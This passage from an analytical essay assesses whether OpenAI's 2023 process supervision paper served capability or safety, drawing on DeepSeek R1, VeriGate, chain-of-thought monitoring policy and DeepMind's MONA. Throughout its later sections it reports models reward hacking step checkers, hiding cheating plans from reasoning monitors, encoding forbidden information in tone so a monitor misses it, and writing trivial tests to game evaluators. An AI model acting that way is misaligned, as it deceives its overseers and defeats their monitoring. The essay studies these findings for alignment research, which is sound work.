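The paper's origins also support the capability reading. It came out of an effort by an OpenAI team known as MathGen to improve mathematical reasoning. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (November 2023) that OpenAI had combined its "Math Gen" and "Code Gen" teams into an "AI scientist" group. The group was reportedly exploring how to make existing models reason better and eventually do scientific work. Alex Wei, who helped build an OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, described being on a team also called MathGen in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). He called mathematics a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, and said the aim was to develop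 methods that also work elsewhere.

A model that checks reasoning is useful for improving capability whether or not it improves safety. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q\* project* traces the 2023 paper back to OpenAI's 2021 work on grade-school problems, in which a small generator paired with a small checker did about as well as a generator 30 times larger. The article compares this pairing to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which one network proposed moves and another judged the resulting positions. A checker that can judge unfinished reasoning could guide a similar search through possible solutions. The article's author had no inside sources and presented the link to OpenAI's later projects as an educated guess.

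OpenAI's records show that many of the people behind the paper also worked on o1, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in September 2024. Its list of o1 contributors includes 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research. Four of them, Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Sutskever, were among the paper's ten authors. Another four foundational contributors are thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, two of them for helping to assemble its mathematical training text. A fifth author, Bowen Baker, is listed as both an o1 contributor and an internal red teamer, someone who looks for ways to make a model misbehave. Two members of the DeepMind team had also moved to OpenAI, where Francis Song was a foundational contributor to o1 and Jonathan Uesato worked on its tests for dangerous capabilities.

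The researchers' stated aims also support this case. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said that most of the previous two and a half years at OpenAI had gone into making models better at solving math problems. That period includes the 2023 paper.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 with a PRM or on PRM800K, and *o1 a technical primer* notes that outsiders do not know exactly how o1 works. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought but does not explain how the company assigned the rewards. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 93% when a "learned scoring function" ranked 1,000 attempts. This resembles the 2023 work because it is best-of-N with a reward model,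 but the scoring function could have learned from steps, from final answers or from something else.

Some of what the researchers disclosed is evidence against direct reuse. Lightman told Sequoia that the team had built various "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and became convinced of the new approach when a model trained with it outscored all of them. He did not say whether the 2023 PRM was one of those systems. In a talk the following month, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), Giambattista Parascandolo said the solution had been to let the model "develop its own way of reasoning" through reinforcement learning. The 2023 method counted as alignment research because it rewarded a model for following a process that people endorse, which is quite different from letting the model develop its own. The documented links therefore show that the paper belonged to a successful program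 to build more capable models, but not that its safety method became part of those models.

The researchers' aims also don't settle whether the method is safe. A team that wants better mathematics scores can discover a safer way to train models, and Sutskever both helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team and contributed to o1. Lightman and colleagues wrote that they released the PRM800K dataset in the hope of encouraging alignment research, but anyone could also use it to build a better mathematics model.

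### Alignment methods that also improve capability

OpenAI's defenders can also reply that useful alignment methods often make models more capable. The usual example is training with human feedback, which was meant to make models do what people want and also made them more useful. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier results on mathematical reasoning in which the error rate fell from 81.1% for GPT-3 to 41.8% for InstructGPT. The models may have differed in other ways, so human feedback may not explain the whole drop. In the same results, Codex, a model specialized for writing code, had an error rate of 23.3%, so a large gain in reasoning is not a sign of alignment.

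The reply defeats the simplest form of the objection, because OpenAI's adoption argument requires a method that improves performance, so a performance gain cannot count against it. But the argument also depends on evidence that the method makes models safer. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, it measured whether people preferred the model's answers and how often the model made things up, as well as its benchmark scores. For process supervision, OpenAI measured only benchmark scores, and relied on argument and the small DeepMind study to support the claim that the method makes models safer.

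## Whether later evidence supports the safety claims

The dispute over the 2023 paper is about whether step-level feedback still improves performance when developers use it to train the generator, and whether a model becomes safer when its training rewards reasoning that people approve of. The paper's experiments left both questions open.

### Step rewards during training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried PRMs while building R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 when it came out in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. The first is that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. The second is that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels do not scale. The third is that a generator trained against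 a learned PRM ends up reward hacking, or earning high rewards in ways its developers did not want. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the training.

DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning mainly on outcomes, using fixed rules to check final answers in mathematics and running tests on code. Guo and colleagues still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, which is what OpenAI had tested in 2023, but they judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. They gave no figures for the failed attempts, so their conclusion is an experienced team's judgment rather than a measured comparison.

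R1 also confirmed one of OpenAI's 2023 worries. An early version trained purely on outcomes produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a small positive alignment tax.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report the numbers that DeepSeek left out, though for much smaller models. They trained two open models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In one condition, they rewarded each solution with the product of its PRM step scores, the formula that Lightman and colleagues had used to rank solutions. In another, they based the reward only on the final answer.

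VeriGate itself combines the two. The outcome-based method that Agrawal and colleagues started from samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every solution is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. This happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for the smaller model before training. VeriGate uses the PRM only on such problems, and rewards each step according to the scores of that step and the ones after it. Averaging the published scores over six mathematics benchmarks gives these results:

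| Training reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of PRM step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate (step rewards only when all answers are wrong) | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Rewarding the product of step scores instead of final answers made the smaller model much worse and the larger one slightly worse. Agrawal and colleagues also found clear signs of reward hacking on a set of hard problems. The smaller model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the PRM used to train it, but only 0.03 from a different PRM. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the first had mostly learned to write solutions that one particular PRM scored highly.

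VeriGate's gains are modest, at 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, and the second depends heavily on one extra correct answer on a 30-question exam. For the smaller model, an improved method that used only final answers averaged 26.6%, which achieved more than half of VeriGate's gain. Step scores seem to help where every sampled answer is wrong, which fits the 2023 explanation that they show a model which part of a failed solution was good.

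Other recent work suggests that good step checkers may not need any human step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a solution, reason about it, label each step, and then judge whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded only the final judgment. Because checking the steps helps a model reach the right judgment, training on the judgment also improved the checking.

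The new method's best model, trained on 3,200 solutions, scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. A model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5. The comparison favors the new method because its base model was newer and scored 60.3 before this training, but the training still added almost 25 points without using step labels. This gain fits DeepMind's earlier finding that an outcome reward model (ORM) can learn to check steps from outcome labels alone. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools or talks to customers, the same base model improved by only 5.4 points, from 43.7% to 49.1%, probably because individual steps are less predictive of whether the whole task will succeed.

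These results weaken the claim of a negative alignment tax. The 2023 advantage came only from ranking solutions. When a generator is trained against a PRM, the sign of the tax depends on how developers use the scores. For the smaller model in the *VeriGate* experiments, the tax was about 15 points when the product of step scores replaced the final-answer reward, and minus 3 points when step rewards only filled gaps in the final-answer reward. Larger models with better PRMs might do better, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost much less. But DeepSeek was competing on performance and chose outcome rewards, which undercuts the adoption argument. Leike's 2023 doubt about whether step feedback would stay competitive was justified.

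### OpenAI's rule against supervising reasoning

OpenAI also came to rely on rewarding outcomes, and its chief scientist now gives a safety reason for doing so. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's main bet for checking whether alignment training has worked is to monitor chains of thought. If training rewards only the results of a model's reasoning, the reasoning "has no direct incentive in training to hide any misaligned ideas or objectives", so developers can read it for warning signs. If they also reward or punish the reasoning, the model may learn to write what they want to see.

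OpenAI adopted this view early. Pachocki dates the first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, around the time "Let's Verify Step by Step" appeared, and says the company understood the potential of monitoring while developing these models. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid future pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Pachocki says OpenAI has since "strived to maintain" the rule, but not that it has always succeeded.

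Google accidentally tested the reasoning behind this rule. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model kept taking shortcuts. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26% during the run, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

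The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run from after the thoughts had stopped being visible in training, and in that run the mentions stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably made the model mention shortcuts less. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since models can learn those from ordinary outcome training. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so reading its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

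OpenAI researchers including Pachocki and Bowen Baker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had warned of the same danger in 2025. Their paper, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, found that penalizing a model's thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide them.

Leaving reasoning alone does not guarantee that it stays informative. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

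- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary around unsupervised reasoning is blurring.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Outcome training can also corrupt the reasoning directly. Pachocki warns that a model whose reasoning seems aligned can learn to distort it when trained enough on very hard objectives. OpenAI had a similar worry about outcome supervision in 2023. Pachocki proposes keeping the reasoning readable so that people can notice the problem, while OpenAI's 2023 proposal was to reward the reasoning steps instead of the outcome.

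### How far the later policy is a reversal

OpenAI's two positions conflict most directly over interpretability, though both depend on people reading the model's reasoning. In 2023, the company expected that rewarding human-approved steps would make that reasoning easier to interpret. Under its current policy, it assumes that such rewards could make the reasoning less trustworthy, because the model would learn to write for its evaluators.

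Google's accidental penalty conflicts with the 2023 case less than it seems to, because the 2023 labelers marked whether a mathematical step was correct. A model that wrongly factors 200,000 as 2^9 · 5^4 can earn a better label by factoring it correctly, which improves its reasoning. But if a model is penalized for writing that it plans to cheat, it can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing the plan down. Google's result is strong evidence against penalizing stated plans to cheat, but much weaker evidence about labeling steps for correctness.

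Correctness labels can still encourage a generator to conceal its reasoning. A generator trained on the product of step scores could raise its reward by leaving out doubtful steps, since each step scored below 100% lowers the product. It could also reach an answer by a method people would reject, then write an acceptable derivation for it. Neither the 2022 study nor the 2023 study tested for such concealment, but the hacked solutions in the *VeriGate* experiments show that a generator can learn to imitate the look of good reasoning.

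The kind of text being rewarded also matters. The 2023 generator wrote a single text that was both its reasoning and the solution a user would read. A reasoning model such as o1 first writes a long private chain of thought, including ideas it abandons, and then a separate answer. A developer could reward clear and correct steps in the answer without grading the private reasoning, which would keep part of the 2023 method without breaking OpenAI's later rule. Pachocki says that developers commonly have another AI judge whether a model's actions fit a set of written principles, and reward the model accordingly. OpenAI still rewards behavior that an evaluator approves of, but tries not to apply those rewards to the reasoning.

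The later policy is therefore a reversal for private chains of thought, where the 2023 argument would matter most today. It does not settle whether process supervision could make a model's visible work safer.

### A version that rewards foresight

The best remaining version of the 2023 safety argument comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" for AI agents that act over several steps and might find plans that people cannot understand well enough to judge.

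Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. This lets the agent learn to set up a later payoff, including one that depends on deceiving its evaluators. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's prediction:

- Ordinary training: reward for this action + expected rewards from all later actions.
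- MONA: reward for this action + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained this way can still follow long plans, but it earns no extra reward for a plan whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model of this training, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present opinion.

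The clearest experiment on the MONA training method used a small Gemini model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests.

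Both models received the same feedback at each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the code could also reinforce the earlier choice of tests. This matters for the 2023 claim because it shows that feedback on every step does not by itself prevent reward hacking. Developers also have to stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

In a second experiment, on hidden reasoning, the model summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this.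 With MONA, the model was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, probably because it had avoided mentioning nationality even before training. This matters for OpenAI's policy too, because a model can write misleading text without any reward for hiding things if its earlier training made it likely to avoid saying them.

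MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the trained model again learned to encode nationality. In an accompanying post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards that developers derive by working backward from outcomes. That excludes some of the automatic labeling methods that made PRMs cheap, and arguably also the step checker that Fan and colleagues trained on outcomes. PRM800K's human labels come closer to meeting the requirement, but its labelers saw the correct answers. The step signals that are now cheapest and most accurate in mathematics are therefore poorly suited to supporting the safety argument.

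MONA also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, and in some programming runs the model wrote code that just listed the expected test answers. A model may also pursue a harmful plan for reasons that did not come from its rewards. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, whose author considers MONA the same idea as Karnofsky's earlier proposal, objects that each approved step comes from thinking that nobody sees. During that thinking, a capable AI could learn to plan and to predict what its evaluators will accept.

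That objection also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Karnofsky's version lets an AI think for hours in private, as long as it cannot act on the world and people judge the step it then proposes. Developers could in principle approve or reject an agent's proposed actions this way while leaving the agent's reasoning unsupervised, as OpenAI's rule requires. The agent would still have an incentive to make its proposals sound better than they are, but its unsupervised reasoning might help people notice when it does.

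MONA does not support the claim of a negative alignment tax. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and an agent trained with it will miss excellent strategies that no overseer can appreciate in advance. Their example is the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* is more pessimistic and suggests that the tax is "potentially infinite", because an AI limited in this way might achieve nothing important. That estimate assumes future systems built quite differently from language models.

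In the comments on the MONA post, one of the method's inventors agreed with a commenter that the 2022 and 2023 papers on process supervision were about capabilities, while MONA was about safety. The inventor also said that one reason for writing the MONA paper was to separate the safety benefit from other work called "process supervision".
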